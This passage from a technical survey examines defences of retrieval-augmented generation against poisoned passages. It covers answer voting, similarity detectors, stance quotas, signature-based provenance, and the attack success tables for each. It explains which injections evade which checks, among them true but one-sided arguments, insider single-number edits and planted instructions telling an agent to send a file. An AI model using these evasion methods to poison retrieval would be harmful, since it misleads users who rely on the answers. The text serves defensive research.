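Some disagreements come from the question. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) calls a question ambiguous if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on which Georgia the user means. By contrast, a request for advice on organising a desk has one meaning and many compatible answers. A contradiction model would probably flag Tbilisi and Atlanta, while a vote that compares exact strings would split on the desk question.

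Honest passages can also appear to disagree because they define a term differently. Cattan and colleagues found search snippets that gave 1933, 1937 and 1955 as the year Toyota "first came". The full articles referred to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of an early car, so they appear to conflict when each is reduced to a year.

Picking the largest group discards a valid answer that fewer sources support. RAMDocs, the benchmark from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, has 500 questions with an average of 2.2 valid answers each. One to three documents support each valid answer, and some questions also come with false or irrelevant documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. In a separate test without false documents, each question had two valid answers. As the number of documents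 supporting one answer rose from one to three, the accuracy of ordinary RAG fell by up to 8%, because the reader model tended to omit the other answer.

The same researchers built MADAM-RAG to preserve such answers. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model, lets the copies revise their answers over up to three rounds, and has an aggregator combine the results. If two documents describe different people called Michael Jordan, the system can report both birth years. With Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 34.4% on RAMDocs, compared with 32.6% for ordinary RAG. Its accuracy still fell as the researchers added more false documents.

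Allowing several answers also makes false ones harder to reject. A passage that gives the year as 1947 might describe a second Harlan Bridge, and the system would need outside evidence to determine that there is only one.

### Honest passages that agree too closely

Methods that look for tight groups have the opposite problem, because they can delete honest passages that resemble each other. Most of the benign questions on which CoordGuard lowered accuracy depended on one source of evidence. For example, if an operator splits an encyclopedia article about the Harlan Bridge into passages, three of them might reach the reader. They would share a subject and style, but each could contain different facts. Removing duplicates would leave all three, and CoordGuard could then delete the only useful source.

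If the system recorded which document each passage came from, a detector could discount similarity between passages from the same article, and a voting scheme could count that article only once. Neither change would show whether the article was correct.

News agencies create the same pattern across many publishers, as in the reprints Metales and colleagues found. Suppose an agency misprints the opening year as 1947 and three newspapers carry its report. The context then looks like case C, although nobody attacked the system, and a vote would return 1947. CoordGuard might delete the reprints and help the reader, but anyone who treated its alarm as proof of an attack would be wrong. If the agency had printed the correct year, 1931, the same deletion would remove it.

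Websites that copy Wikipedia can also preserve errors that its editors have since fixed. Semnani and colleagues found that many of the editor-tagged contradictions in an earlier dataset no longer existed. When a retriever returns several old copies alongside the corrected page, a majority vote can favor the error.

### Injected passages that contradict nothing

An attacker can slant an answer using only true statements. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added accurate but one-sided documents on 210 controversial questions. They scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, then averaged the scores. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic, answers from all four models shifted towards the attacker's side.

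Injected passages that make true arguments for the same side rarely contradict one another. They contradict passages that argue for the other side, but honest passages on a controversial question also contradict each other. The injected passages may use different arguments and wording, so they need not form a tight group. Comparing the answer with the model's answer without retrieved passages could reveal a shift, but the model's answer without them may also be slanted.

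Yang and colleagues instead control the mix of views. Their system classifies candidate passages by stance, gives the reader model two supporting passages, two opposing ones and one neutral one, and instructs it to avoid bias. This moved the average score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350, depending on the direction and size of the attack.

In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) measure stance without labelled examples. They take passages with different views on one topic and find the direction in which their embeddings vary most. A passage's position along that direction is its polarization score. Across 350 passages, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with stance ratings by a language model. A filter that uses these scores reduced the slant in answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6.

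Both methods examine the range of opinions in the retrieved set, which can be one-sided even when all its passages are consistent. Neither can supply a view that no retrieved passage expresses. Quotas can also create false balance. One of Wu and Saxena's example questions is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. Giving each side two passages would make the evidence look far more evenly divided than it is. Yang and colleagues restrict their method to questions without a widely accepted answer. A live system would have to identify those questions, and the models that Cattan and colleagues tested often misclassified the type of conflict.

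*RAGuard* excludes three attacks from its threat model: manipulating opinions, flooding the results with irrelevant passages, and planting instructions. These attacks need not contradict anything. The table shows which consistency signals could detect each type of content.

| Injected content | Isolated answers or contradictions | Similarity between passages | Closed-book answer | Leave-one-out answer |
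| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True but one-sided arguments | No, because each passage adds support for its side | Only if the passages are unusually alike | Sometimes, if the model's own view is balanced | Rarely, because other passages maintain the slant |
| Irrelevant passages that displace useful ones | Only as many "I don't know" answers | Only if the passages form a tight group | Yes, if the model knows an answer that the context lacks | No, because the remaining passages still lack the answer |
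| An instruction that leaves the answer intact | No, because the answers agree | Only if the text is unusual for the topic | No, because the answer matches | No, unless the system also compares actions |

Retrieving irrelevant passages is an ambiguous sign of injection, because a collection with no injected documents may also lack the answer. Retrieving more passages might recover evidence that the irrelevant ones displaced, but it would not show whether an attacker had added them.

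The reader could still correctly answer 1931 when an injected passage contains an instruction for an AI agent to send a file to someone else. The system could compare the agent's proposed actions with and without each passage, but that goes beyond checking factual consistency. A detector trained to recognise instructions, such as Rai's, is a more direct safeguard.

### Multi-step questions and long answers

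Suppose a question asks what year an engineer's longest bridge opened. One honest passage names the bridge, and another gives its opening year, 1931. An injected passage says that the engineer's longest bridge opened in 1947. Reading the passages separately and taking a vote fails here because neither honest passage gives the answer alone, so 1947 gets the only vote.

Even without the injected passage, removing either honest passage changes the answer from 1931 to "I don't know". With the similarity value used earlier, both passages score about 0.70, so a leave-one-out filter that always removes the highest-scoring passage would delete one of them. *RAGuard* acknowledges that its signal weakens on multi-step questions, where removing passages changes the answer even without an attack.

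Grouping passages by similarity may do less damage on HotpotQA. Li and colleagues attribute CoordGuard's smaller loss of clean accuracy there to the structure of the benign evidence. A passage about an engineer and another about a bridge are less likely to form one tight group than several passages about the same bridge.

If the system splits the question into steps, as Xiang and colleagues suggest, each step needs its own supporting passages, so five passages may give only two or three votes per step. Errors also accumulate. If the result at each of two steps were right 84% of the time, independently of the other, both would be right only about 70% of the time.

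Long answers similarly need to be split into separate claims. Semnani and colleagues break text into short statements that a person can check individually, then search the whole collection for anything that contradicts each one. This search can find evidence that the original retrieval missed. However, their best fully automated system had an AUC of only 0.75, so they designed it to help human editors.

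Even an accurate checker would find many honest conflicts in long answers. If an answer contained 20 independent facts from Wikipedia, and 3.3% of such facts had a contradiction elsewhere, about 49% of answers would contain at least one disputed fact. The system could mark the disputed claim and show both sources, since discarding the whole answer would be excessive.

### Adding evidence of origin

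The text alone cannot distinguish an honest update from an injected passage with the same wording. Information about origin sometimes can, provided the attacker does not control it. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, proposes that publishers sign their documents with a private key. The system checks each signature when a document enters the collection, which blocks unsigned documents and forgeries. It also assigns each source a trust value τ, from 1.0 for laws and official registers to 0.1 for unsigned text, and ranks passages by

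similarity to the question × τ^α,

where α controls how strongly trust affects the ranking.

With α = 1, an unsigned injected passage with a similarity of 0.88 scores 0.088, while a government agency's page with a similarity of 0.84 and a trust value of 0.8 scores 0.672. But an honest local historian's unsigned page gets the same penalty as the injected passage. Even with a similarity of 0.88, the historian's page would rank below an agency page with a similarity of 0.12, which would score 0.096. Trust weighting can therefore discard a correct minority source before any vote.

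Signatures cannot stop an insider with a valid key, so Patil adds checks based on embeddings. These checks flag a new document if it is close to a trusted one without being nearly identical, has too few similar documents, or lies far from the average for its topic. The table shows attack success in tests with 500 passages and 200 questions.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | Content checks only | Both |
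| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsigned documents | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged signatures | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden text in documents | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The content checks did as well alone as they did with signatures, so these results don't show that signatures improve detection. Signatures add protection that doesn't depend on the wording of an attack. Patil also simulated RobustRAG, which allowed at most 0.5% of attacks to succeed, so the test may have been too easy to distinguish between good defences.

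The reported false positive rate of zero calls for similar caution because the test may not have included honest updates. The content checks examine only new documents, but the listed test material consists of 500 established passages and 63 attack documents. A genuine change to a benefit payment would resemble the official page it replaces, which is one of the patterns the checks flag.

When an insider changed one number in each of 20 documents, the attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time despite the full defence. The edited and original texts had an average embedding similarity of 0.996. Storing a hash of each document, a short code that changes whenever the text does, would reveal the edit, but someone would still have to decide whether it was an attack or a correction.

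Patil also gives a theoretical limit for attackers who cannot sign documents. If a fraction p of the collection has valid signatures, attack success should be at most (1 − p) times the undefended rate. That argument works only if the system refuses new unsigned documents, in which case these attackers cannot add anything. If the system accepts them, attack success need not be proportional to the unsigned share, because a few well-placed texts can be enough to mislead the reader. Even a collection that is 99% signed could remain highly vulnerable.

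A valid signature identifies a publisher but does not show that a document is true, current or balanced. Ahmed and colleagues built their outdated documents from official sources, which could have signed every one of them. A source with a good reputation can still be wrong about one fact, and an attacker can build a good reputation before planting a lie. Publication history can reveal a recent edit or a newly created site, but honest publishers also make corrections and start new sites.

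Giving this information to the reader may not be enough. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models followed recency more consistently than explicit information about reliability. A false passage with a recent date could therefore outweigh an older one with a better reliability label. Instead of leaving the weighing to the reader, the system can apply trust weights, or count related sources as one, before it builds the prompt.

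Signatures are most practical for a closed collection with known publishers, such as a company's policies, where the operator can reject all other documents. Patil notes that the US Government Publishing Office signs the Federal Register, but most government documents have no such system, and the tests used simulated signatures.

Most honest pages on the open web are unsigned, so refusing unsigned text would discard much of the useful evidence. Knowing where passages come from can still improve the count. In case C, evidence that one publisher produced all three injected passages would justify counting them as one source, which would leave a tie. A signed entry from the county's bridge register could break the tie if the retriever found it.
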